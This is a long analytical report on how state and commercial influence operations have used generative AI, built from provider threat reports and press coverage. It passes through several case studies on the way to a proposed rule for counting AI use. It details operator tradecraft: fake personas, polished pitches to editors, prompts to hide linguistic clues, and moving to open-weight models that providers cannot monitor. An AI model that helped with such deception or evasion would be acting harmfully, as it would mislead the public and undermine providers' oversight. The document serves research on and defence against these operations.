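# Why little malicious use of generative AI in influence operations has been observed, and what would show that it is rising

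## What was expected of generative AI in influence operations, and what was seen

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It may be run by a state body, a hired firm or one person, and its audience may be foreign or domestic. In the best-known case, around the 2016 US presidential election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio, video or code on request) seems well suited to such work, and researchers have warned since 2019 that it would transform covert propaganda. For years afterwards, investigators found few operators using it to write anything, and what those few wrote reached almost no one. As of late 2026, investigators have found many cases, though most still reach only small audiences.

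*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation by whether the effort is deceptive, not whether its message is false, so a true story counts if invented local residents spread it. An operation also doesn't have to persuade anyone. Some aim to rouse people who already agree, and others aim only to distract, because a flood of irrelevant posts can crowd out a story the operator dislikes. What AI can add depends on the aim, since a distraction campaign needs many posts but they don't have to be well written.

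### How an operation runs, and where AI fits

An influence operation has roughly five stages, which operators often combine. The first is planning, when operators choose an audience, learn what it argues about and decide what message to push. A language model can help by summarising posts in a language they read poorly.

Someone then has to produce the content. Written content is mostly either short comments from supposed ordinary citizens or long articles for supposed news sites, and the articles take time and expertise. Goldstein and colleagues describe the Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists plagiarised one another until an editor who had received one of their submissions noticed and began to investigate. A model that writes a new article in seconds removes the need to plagiarise.

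Operators also build accounts to serve as the content's apparent authors, each with a name, a face and a biography. Image models generate the faces, and language models write the biographies. In the fourth stage, distribution, operators try to get the material in front of real people by pushing a hashtag, paying for fake engagement or placing a claim where a more reputable outlet will repeat it. A model can write replies that make a post look popular, but it cannot by itself get real people to read the post.

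The last task is reporting to whoever funds the operation, and AI can help with this too. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have a history of inflating the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses.

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out a series of actions with little human direction, such as opening an account, posting from it, and reading and answering the replies. Agents therefore extend automation from writing to running accounts and distributing content, where good writing alone helps little.

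Who can observe malicious use depends on where the model runs. A model provider such as OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers, so it can track requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. When Goldstein and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2022, the most capable models were either wholly private or available only through providers who could monitor their use, but moderately capable ones were already free to download. They judged that any state and many firms could adapt one of these to a specific task.

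### The predictions, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave fear of malicious use as the reason and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing as possible uses. It also argued that such models, together with advances in synthetic images, audio and video, were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. GPT-2's output was uneven. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

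OpenAI then published larger versions of GPT-2 in steps, which it called staged release, so that outsiders could study each one before the next appeared. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. It also cited a survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had by then shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. In much of the later record, too, models produced convincing text in tests, while observers saw little malicious use and acknowledged that they could not see all of it.

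GPT-3 followed in 2020. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested the model on six common propaganda tasks. GPT-3 excelled at writing varied short messages on a theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did well at expanding a headline into a story and, in a small test, reasonably well at rewriting news articles with a new slant. It also easily mimicked the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. For messages meant to target particular groups or change minds, the researchers had a person choose among the model's outputs. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

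Despite that result, CSET expected GPT-3 to help people produce far more messages of moderate to high quality, but not to replace all of the people. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the researchers as saying that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency. They called a future of automated deception plausible but not inevitable, and said it was hard to know whether governments would choose it. They advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread the messages, because detecting machine-written text would be much harder.

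Goldstein and colleagues published the fullest forecast in January 2023, after a workshop with 30 specialists. It starts from the falling cost of text, which would let more people afford to run an operation, give an edge to firms that sell propaganda for hire, and help existing campaigns grow. Expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, would become cheaper. New tactics would become possible, such as chatbots that argue with targets one at a time and articles rewritten for each kind of reader. Messages would improve most where the staff know little of the target's language or culture. They would also be harder to trace, because investigators had often caught operations by finding identical text pasted across many accounts, and a model can phrase the same point differently every time.

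The cost argument comes with a calculation. Suppose a worker earns a wage w per hour and can either write h posts in that hour or review r posts drafted by a model. Suppose also that a share p of the drafts is usable and that each draft costs c to generate. Writing n posts by hand costs nw/h. Getting n usable posts from the model takes n/p drafts, each of which someone must generate and review, so the cost is (n/p)(c + w/r). For a model that already exists c is close to zero, and the machine route is then cheaper whenever

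r/h > 1/p.

If a worker earns $10 an hour and writes 10 posts in that time, each post costs $1. If the same worker can instead review 100 model-written drafts an hour, and one in five is usable, the hour yields 20 posts at 50 cents each. The model saves money as long as reviewing its drafts costs less per usable post than writing by hand. That condition is easy to meet, and Goldstein and colleagues thought it likely that some campaigns already met it. But this calculation leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution. If writing takes up a tenth of an operator's budget, even a model that made writing free would cut total spending by at most a tenth.

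Researchers were very confident that language models would be useful to operators, but much less sure how. Their evidence came mostly from people who were not operators. A medical student had submitted GPT-2 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. A researcher had adapted a free model to the forum 4chan and posted more than 30,000 of its messages there. These cases showed that one person could use a model to post text in public forums, but not that a propaganda office would want to.

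### What investigators found

Seven months after that forecast, Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023), in *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, reported what Mandiant, Google's threat-intelligence business, had seen. They concluded that "effective operational use remains limited" across both hacking and propaganda, though use in propaganda varied by medium. Since 2019 Mandiant had found numerous operations using AI-generated faces as profile photos, by actors aligned with at least ten countries, including Russia, China, Cuba and El Salvador. Manipulated video had appeared in operations since 2021, including a fake of Ukraine's president announcing surrender in March 2022. Mandiant had seen almost no AI-generated audio. It had not yet observed any operation using a language model to produce text, the use that all the forecasts above addressed. The closest case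 was a pro-China network, DRAGONBRIDGE, complaining that ChatGPT applied double standards to China.

In August 2023, "little use" was an accurate description of AI-generated text in influence operations, but not of AI-generated faces. The effects also varied. DRAGONBRIDGE's AI-generated images of American leaders drew no significant engagement, but US share prices dipped briefly in May 2023 after accounts including the Russian state broadcaster RT and a fake Bloomberg feed shared an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. Cantos and colleagues expected operators to adopt language models quickly.

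Nine months later, AI-generated text had appeared in influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company's first report devoted to such operations, described five that OpenAI had disrupted in three months.

| Operation | Origin | What its staff used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Short political comments in Russian and English; fixing code for a Telegram bot |
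| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines; turning news articles into Facebook posts |
| Spamouflage | China | Research on social media activity; posts in languages including Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean; fixing website and database code |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles; headlines; website tags |
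| Zero Zeno | STOIC, an Israeli company | Articles and comments for several platforms |

All five operations produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. This supports the forecast about cost and foreign languages, and STOIC fits the forecast about firms for hire. OpenAI's list of uses does not include the predicted personal chatbots or articles tailored to each reader. Every operation mixed AI material with hand-written posts or memes copied from elsewhere. Some generated replies to their own posts to simulate interest, and operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation's content has spread. A score of 2 means the operation was active on several platforms but real communities did not pick up its content.

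The finding about reach is fairly solid for these five operations. The report is a weak guide to how many operators were using AI, because OpenAI could look only at its own customers and did not always know where their output went.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, described real-world use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread". This description covers scams, sales agents and companion apps as well as political propaganda. The report lists AI use in influence operations as confirmed and says it has likely helped keep their activity high, since several sources describe operators using AI to work at larger scale. But it found a lack of systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or worked better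 than manipulation by humans. In experiments, AI text persuades at least as well as text by non-experts, but AI providers' investigations of real operations had found little sign that people widely shared the output of those that used AI.

Bengio and colleagues offer some reasons for the gap: distribution often costs more than writing, people have more to lose by changing their minds in real life than in an experiment, and competing views may dilute the influence of any one source. They also cite an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This estimate covers only flagged posts and doesn't measure how many operations use AI. An operator who uses a model to translate a human-written article or plan a campaign may post nothing that would be classified as AI-generated.

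### A different puzzle by late 2026

The shortage of cases that needed explaining in 2023 and 2024 is over. OpenAI's reports now span two and a half years, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added a Russian and an Iranian case in October 2026. Audiences have grown much less than the list of cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake-expert operation that still appears to have reached relatively few people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, argues that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

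Meanwhile, some of the activity has moved to where AI providers cannot monitor it. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported crude campaigns that agents ran on freely downloadable Chinese models. Any explanation must now account for both the small reach of the many known cases and the unknown amount of use that no provider can see. A claim that AI use is "low" therefore needs a date and must specify whether it refers to the number of operators, the volume of content or the size of the audience.

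There are four possible explanations for why so little malicious use has been observed. The detection explanation is that use is common but mostly goes unseen. The skill-and-cost explanation is that operators lack the skill, the incentive or the need to use AI well. The effectiveness explanation is that propaganda has too little effect, or reaches too few people, for better content to matter. The safeguards explanation is that refusals, account bans and the risk of exposure keep operators away. All four can be partly true because operators differ. For example, a ministry with a guaranteed budget may see no reason to improve its posts, while a hired firm runs an open-weight model that nobody outside the firm can observe.

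## Deciding what counts as use

An analyst has to decide what "use" means before testing any of these explanations, because the same operations can show heavy use on one measure and almost none on another. Suppose 20 known operations each publish 1,000 items a month, and 16 of them each use a model to make 50 of those items. Then 80% of the operations use AI, but AI accounts for only 4% of what they publish. If a person wrote the only item that a newspaper picked up that month, AI may not have helped any of the operations reach more people.

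### Five things an analyst might count

The simplest measure is the number of operations that use AI. An operation counts even if only one of its accounts is caught. OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Totals like this are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had given a larger figure a year earlier, more than 40 networks, because it also counted hackers and scammers. A count of operations also gives the same weight to a firm that generates thousands of comments and to one where an employee once asked AI for a headline.

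The share of an operation's output made with AI is closer to what the early forecasts were about. To calculate it, an analyst needs the operation's total output, which outsiders rarely know, and a rule for counting mixed work. If a person writes an article in Russian and a model translates it into Spanish, an analyst could reasonably count the Spanish version as wholly AI-made or as not AI-made at all. The share can also differ between parts of one operation. The Russian accounts that OpenAI banned in August 2026 used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel, but *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes the institute's own publications as copied research, some of it credited to scholars who hadn't written it.

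An analyst can also record which stages of an operation use AI, from planning to reporting. Staff of a Chinese operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review used ChatGPT at several stages. They generated posts and replies to them. They also generated comments criticising a Taiwanese game whose players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party, then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that they also used OpenAI's tools for a performance review of how they had set up and run the operation. An analyst who studied only the published posts would have missed the performance review.

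Reach is the number of real people who see an operation's content. Writers often fail to distinguish the audience an operation got with AI from the audience it would have got without it. AI's contribution is the difference between the two. Investigators can estimate the first from views and shares, but nobody observes the second, so they have to argue for an estimate based on how the content spread. OpenAI made a claim about this difference in May 2024, when it summarized its first five cases and said the operations had gained no significant audience because of its services.

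Finally, an analyst might count changes in opinion or behaviour, which is what most people worry about. View counts don't measure these changes. Researchers would have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, which they can seldom do with a covert operation.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually report an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then at the social media analysis firm Graphika, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. He based it on things an outsider can observe as soon as material appears, so that investigators could compare operations without waiting for evidence about public opinion.

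| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news coverage |
| 5 | Amplification by a prominent person, such as a celebrity or politician |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

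*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2. The Burke Institute campaign reached the lower end of Category 3. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that most of the campaign's social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One operator had used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

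The scale measures how far a story spreads, not whether it persuades anyone, so a politician who repeats a story to condemn it raises the score just as an admirer would. The score is also not a count of views. A Russian operation called Stop News ran a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader. The channel listed some 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media. Those views did not raise the operation's score, while a single remark by a well-known person can lift an operation to 5.

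Ratings can also rest on evidence that the operators faked. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships" with websites based in the UK. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. Nimmo, the scale's author, has since joined OpenAI, which both rates these operations and makes the product the operators used. This makes an outside check more valuable than usual, though it is no reason to reject the ratings.

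For assessing AI use, though, the biggest problem with the scale is that it rates the whole operation, not the AI's contribution. If an operator writes a dull post with a model and also bribes an editor to print a false story, the story determines the score, and a reader who sees "AI-enabled operation, Category 4" will attribute the story's effect to the model.

### Dark Clark

Something like this happened with an operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 and named Dark Clark. Its operators, apparently based in Russia, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

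The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also had ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. But Huo reports that this was a minority of the work.

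The high rating came from a hoax in Peru. By their own account, the operators wrote to schools in May 2026 from a fake email address made to look like that of Lima's education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews around the time of the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting that Poland ban entry to people who profess support for Bandera. Huo cites this public response from a political figure as the reason the operation counts as OpenAI's widest-reaching case. If Poland had adopted the ban because of the story, the operation would have qualified for Category 6.

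Huo and Lautman both describe the operators using ChatGPT after the hoax, when writing up the result for their superiors. Neither describes it writing the email to the schools. The hoax worked because schools obeyed what looked like an official instruction, and because journalists and politicians wanted to take up an existing quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians about Bandera. It apparently led at least one school to hold an event it would not otherwise have held, but no known fact connects that change in behaviour to AI.

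People also did most of the work in the rest of the operation. The operators used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to run the Social Research Center, a self-styled research platform that hired and paid researchers in Latin America who did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing these researchers' original work.

AI was more closely connected to what spread in Bolivia. During protests in May, the operators released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the government issued a denial. If this was one of the recordings that ChatGPT scripted, a model helped make a falsehood that a government thought worth answering, though a person could also have written such a short script with little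 effort.

The internal reports are poor evidence of impact by themselves, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warned against accepting their claims at face value, but it found press stories that matched the Peruvian claim, so the Category 5 rating doesn't depend only on the operators' word.

OpenAI disclosed an Iranian case, Bogus Bylines, at the same time. It has a lower rating but is better evidence that AI can extend an operation's reach. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles and draft pitches to editors, and placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk notes that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles. Some placements took little persuasion. For example, one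 persona posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operators' batches of generated social media comments Category 2.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told Huo that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, whereas the Iranians had used it to write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to do that a few years ago. This is one expert's estimate of R₀, but it is reasonable because the editors who accepted the articles judged them by their text.

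Press coverage can blur these distinctions. Six or seven of the Iranian articles came out each month, and the Russian centre's researchers wrote much of its material themselves. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire. Yet Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, presents the two cases as the latest illustration of state actors using AI to spread propaganda "on a mass scale".

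### Open use of AI and hidden sponsors

Cases are also hard to count when people use AI openly for politics. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied this in Taiwan and India, which both held national elections in 2024. They conducted 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. In Taiwan, they spoke in the weeks around the January election to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. They arrived in India in June, as the results came out, and interviewed both defenders and "creators", meaning political consultants, influencers, advertisers and others who make online content.

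Defenders in both places had expected deepfakes (realistic fake depictions of candidates and events) but saw relatively few. An Indian technology reporter said that people had foreseen a "scorched earth future" but got mostly voter outreach and political memes. Daepp and colleagues classify what people made by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the depiction promotes or attacks its subject. Many depictions were flattering. Indian creators were more interested in persuading people than in fooling them, and they often made the AI obvious, through labels or a cartoonish look, to lower their legal and reputational risks.

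In Taiwan, defenders saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. Interviewees also described AI that rewords a message so that many copies look like independent opinions, and AI that tailors messages to narrow audiences. The 2023 forecast included both uses. An analyst who searched only for deepfakes would have found little in either place and missed both of these uses.

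The study is good evidence of what kinds of use exist, but weak evidence of how common each is. The researchers recruited some interviewees through others, and creators had some reason to describe their work as harmless. In Taiwan, the team interviewed people who monitor propaganda but none who make it.

Their distinction between obvious and hidden AI also differs from the one that defines an influence operation, which is whether the people behind it are hidden. A party that posts a labelled AI cartoon of its own leader is campaigning openly. If a hired firm posts the same cartoon from 50 accounts under invented citizens' names, it is running an influence operation, even though every viewer can tell that AI made the cartoon.

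A related problem arises when one person uses the same method for politics and for retail brands, as in a Kenyan case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel rather than typical. Covert advertising for a shop may break a platform's rules, but it isn't an attempt to shape public opinion or politics, so only the political work belongs in the count. The retail work still matters to the skill-and-cost explanation, because someone who has already paid for a method to sell goods can use it for politics at very little extra cost.

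### The gray zone

A model provider often can't tell from a request whether it is misuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity fell into what it called a gray zone. Someone who asks a model to translate a text, modify code or build a website may be doing ordinary work or running an operation. For example, a translator and a propagandist might paste in the same article about Ukraine and ask for a Spanish translation.

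OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. An account might log in from a country where OpenAI offers no service, translate political comments, and draft a progress report to a superior. The comments might then appear on X under several names. Each of these facts alone could have an innocent explanation, but together they are evidence of an influence operation.

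An analyst who counts only obviously malicious requests will miss most of the translating and coding that operators do with AI, which may be where it saves them the most time. Counting every political translation would instead inflate the total with the work of journalists, students and diplomats.

### A counting rule

An analyst could count an operation as using AI only when it meets three conditions. Its operators hide who is behind an attempt to shape public opinion or politics, a pattern of evidence ties a model's output to them, and they put at least one item that a model wrote, translated, edited or illustrated in front of someone they were trying to influence or deceive. An editor who receives a pitch from an invented journalist counts as such a person. The analyst would record the use of AI for internal reports, planning and website code separately, as support. The analyst would also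 record the operation's Breakout category, but attribute to AI only the spread of items that a model helped to make.

A stricter analyst could require that a model wrote most of the items an operation published, and not count polishing or translation. A looser one could accept any use at any stage, proved or suspected, drop the requirement of concealment, and attribute the operation's full rating to AI. Analysts also have to decide whether refused requests count as use. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operator who asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li. The models refused the operator's requests for inflammatory or personal attacks.

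| Case | Stricter rule | Suggested rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Not counted, since people did most of the work | Counted for the fake documents and audio scripts, without credit for Category 5 | Counted at Category 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Probably counted for its generated comments, at Category 2 | Counted at Category 4, because a model polished the articles | Counted at Category 4 |
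| The Kenyan case | Political work only, if a model wrote most of it | Political work only, if it hid who was behind it | All of it, including the retail work |
| Indian creators' openly AI-made content | Not counted | Not counted unless the sponsor was hidden | Counted |
| AI-reworded messages that defenders suspect | Not counted | Logged as suspected until evidence ties them to an operator | Counted |
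| An operator's translations and website code | Not counted | Translations counted once published; code logged as support | Counted |
| The refused insults to Li Ying | Not counted | Logged as an attempt | Counted |

The looser rule counts all seven cases as use, and the stricter one perhaps one or two. The choice also affects the later argument about causes. The stricter rule makes operators look less interested in AI than they are, because it leaves out the polishing that seems to have helped the Iranian operators most. Under the looser rule, a Polish politician's reaction to a fake email becomes evidence of what AI can do, which makes the effectiveness explanation look weaker than it is.

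## Assembling the record of reported cases

Most of the public evidence comes from two model providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish accounts of operations they have found among their own customers. Academic researchers, journalists and officials have reported other cases. In these cases, an operation's reach has depended less on how its staff used AI than on how they tried to distribute the results. Most operators who posted from fake accounts reached almost nobody. The few who reached a sizeable audience usually did so through a news outlet or a broadcaster.

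### Comments from fake accounts

Investigators have caught the Iranian operation STORM-2035 more than once. Microsoft published findings about it in August 2024, and OpenAI drew on them when it banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts about a week later. The operators had generated long articles for five websites posing as progressive or conservative news outlets, as well as short comments in English and Spanish. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced the comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing the articles on social media and put the operation at the low end of Category 2.

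The operators returned ten months later. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes them asking in Persian for batches of short comments about US, UK, Irish and Venezuelan politics, which accounts posing as residents of those countries then posted on X. A typical post got 150 to 350 views, and the rating fell to Category 1. The lower rating doesn't prove the operators were doing less overall, since they could have written other material with a model that OpenAI doesn't run.

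In early 2025 OpenAI had also banned a set of Iranian accounts whose material resembled STORM-2035's. As Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed, the accounts produced content praising him and denying reports that Syrians disliked him. Some of the accounts made propaganda only occasionally and more often asked for help designing lessons in English and Spanish as foreign languages, which suggests that at least some of the people involved had other work.

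The Russian operation Stop News showed the same mixture when it reappeared in October 2025. Its operators were using OpenAI's models to promote a supposed news brand called Newstop Africa and to make adverts for Russian companies, including some for unlicensed gambling. OpenAI thought this was consistent with a commercial firm selling covert influence alongside ordinary advertising.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) provides the most informative comparison in this group. It describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that publishes openly under its own name. The accounts translated and wrote material for Rybar's channels, but they also wrote comments for X and Telegram accounts that had no visible connection to Rybar and seemed to be in different parts of the world. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from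 the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI. This wasn't an experiment, and the operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts. Still, if the same model wrote all the posts, the use of AI can't explain why some got more views than others.

Outsiders can find such networks without access to a provider's records. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, exposed more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI in a campaign urging Iranians to revolt against their government. They named it PRISONBREAK and judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran it.

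### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI called the first cluster the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for comments and images in which supposed Americans blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills.

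The operators needed to invent few facts. They took a regional newspaper's reporting on a grid operator's capacity auctions, which set what generators earn for promising to be available, and had ChatGPT turn it into comic strips. Fake X accounts posted the strips beside links to real news stories. Americans were already debating whether data centres raise household bills, and the fake accounts hid who was making the argument that they do.

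The same team also wrote for Chinese people living abroad. The operators posed as immigrant students, mothers, clerks and investors in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, urging that a former Chinese police officer now living in America speak about US policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. If it had worked, a real person with a following would have delivered the message.

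The team also used ChatGPT for much of its office work. The operators asked it for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms, and used it to extract usernames from text, format data for spreadsheets, and polish internal reports. One report described a plan to build believable Facebook personas with everyday lives, have the accounts interact so that support looked spontaneous, buy adverts to extend their reach, and keep spare accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones.

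OpenAI called the second cluster "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators generated short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. They asked for the cartoons to show Donald Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Other users asked for assessments of the risk that protests or school-bullying incidents posed to public opinion. A Chinese police office might ask for such assessments, but OpenAI couldn't identify the institution. The operators also worked in Italian, Japanese and traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan.

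OpenAI connected this cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The evidence for the connection is that they reposted the cluster's material and that accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. They also had few or no followers and dated from late 2025. Together these facts make a shared operator likely.

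OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs Category 1. It found no meaningful breakout for the data centre campaign either, but said that team's posts appeared on several platforms, which could put the campaign in Category 2. Most of the posts drew no visible response, so the difference matters little.

OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it depends on data centres and was itself a target. It argued that the campaigns were significant for what they revealed about Chinese operators' intentions, but conceded that they didn't appear to have shifted public opinion. The low rating is the more dependable part of this assessment, since a company that wanted to blame Beijing for opposition to data centres would have had reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach.

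### Invented institutions and real outlets

Two other operations put more effort into seeming trustworthy. A Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 built a think tank, the International Burke Institute, with a street address in Israel, a list of famous experts and a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, about migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

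Fortune (2026) found that the institute's listed experts included scholars who had died before it was founded, and a woman who learned she was listed only when a reporter asked her about it. Fortune also checked archived copies of the site and found nothing published before October 2025, although the web address dated from February. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

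None of the articles on the site came from OpenAI's models. Some seem to have been written by a Slavic speaker and machine-translated. One called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They also generated replies to real Substack writers, typically with a request to follow the institute's channel.

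Most of the promotional posts got few views. AI text was more likely to be read on Telegram, where one operator used ChatGPT to write German posts for a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"). The posts attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. The Telegram channels' larger followings help explain the campaign's Category 3 rating. Using ChatGPT also helped expose the operators, because OpenAI's investigation began with the generated posts and led to the whole institute. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

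Iran's Bogus Bylines went further, because its operators used outlets that already had readers. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how they prepared each submission by giving ChatGPT a draft in English and asking it to judge the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. After approving the model's suggested revisions, they requested a covering email to the editor. They also built up the supposed writers. "Michael Harrison" had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook and a biography written by ChatGPT, so an editor who searched for the name would have found an apparently established writer. "Ervin B. Hoskins" had a weaker disguise, since transparency information on his social media accounts pointed to Iran.

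One Hoskins column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The Washington Post found that it had arrived through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and, trusting PeaceVoice, did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

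Fluent AI writing may not fully explain how the articles got published. Good English was probably necessary, but in Florida a trusted intermediary also mattered, and Daily Kos let the persona post without an editor's approval. The Middle East Monitor is a better test of the writing because it published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that Huo cites. It later took down their author pages.

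Publication also sped up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States. The timing suggests demand for propaganda drove the volume more than any improvement in the models did. The stories had access to the outlets' audiences, but Johnson notes that they often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

Even so, OpenAI found that efforts by Bogus Bylines and the Russian operation Dark Clark to place stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than the campaigns using fake social media accounts. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

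### Anthropic's nine cases

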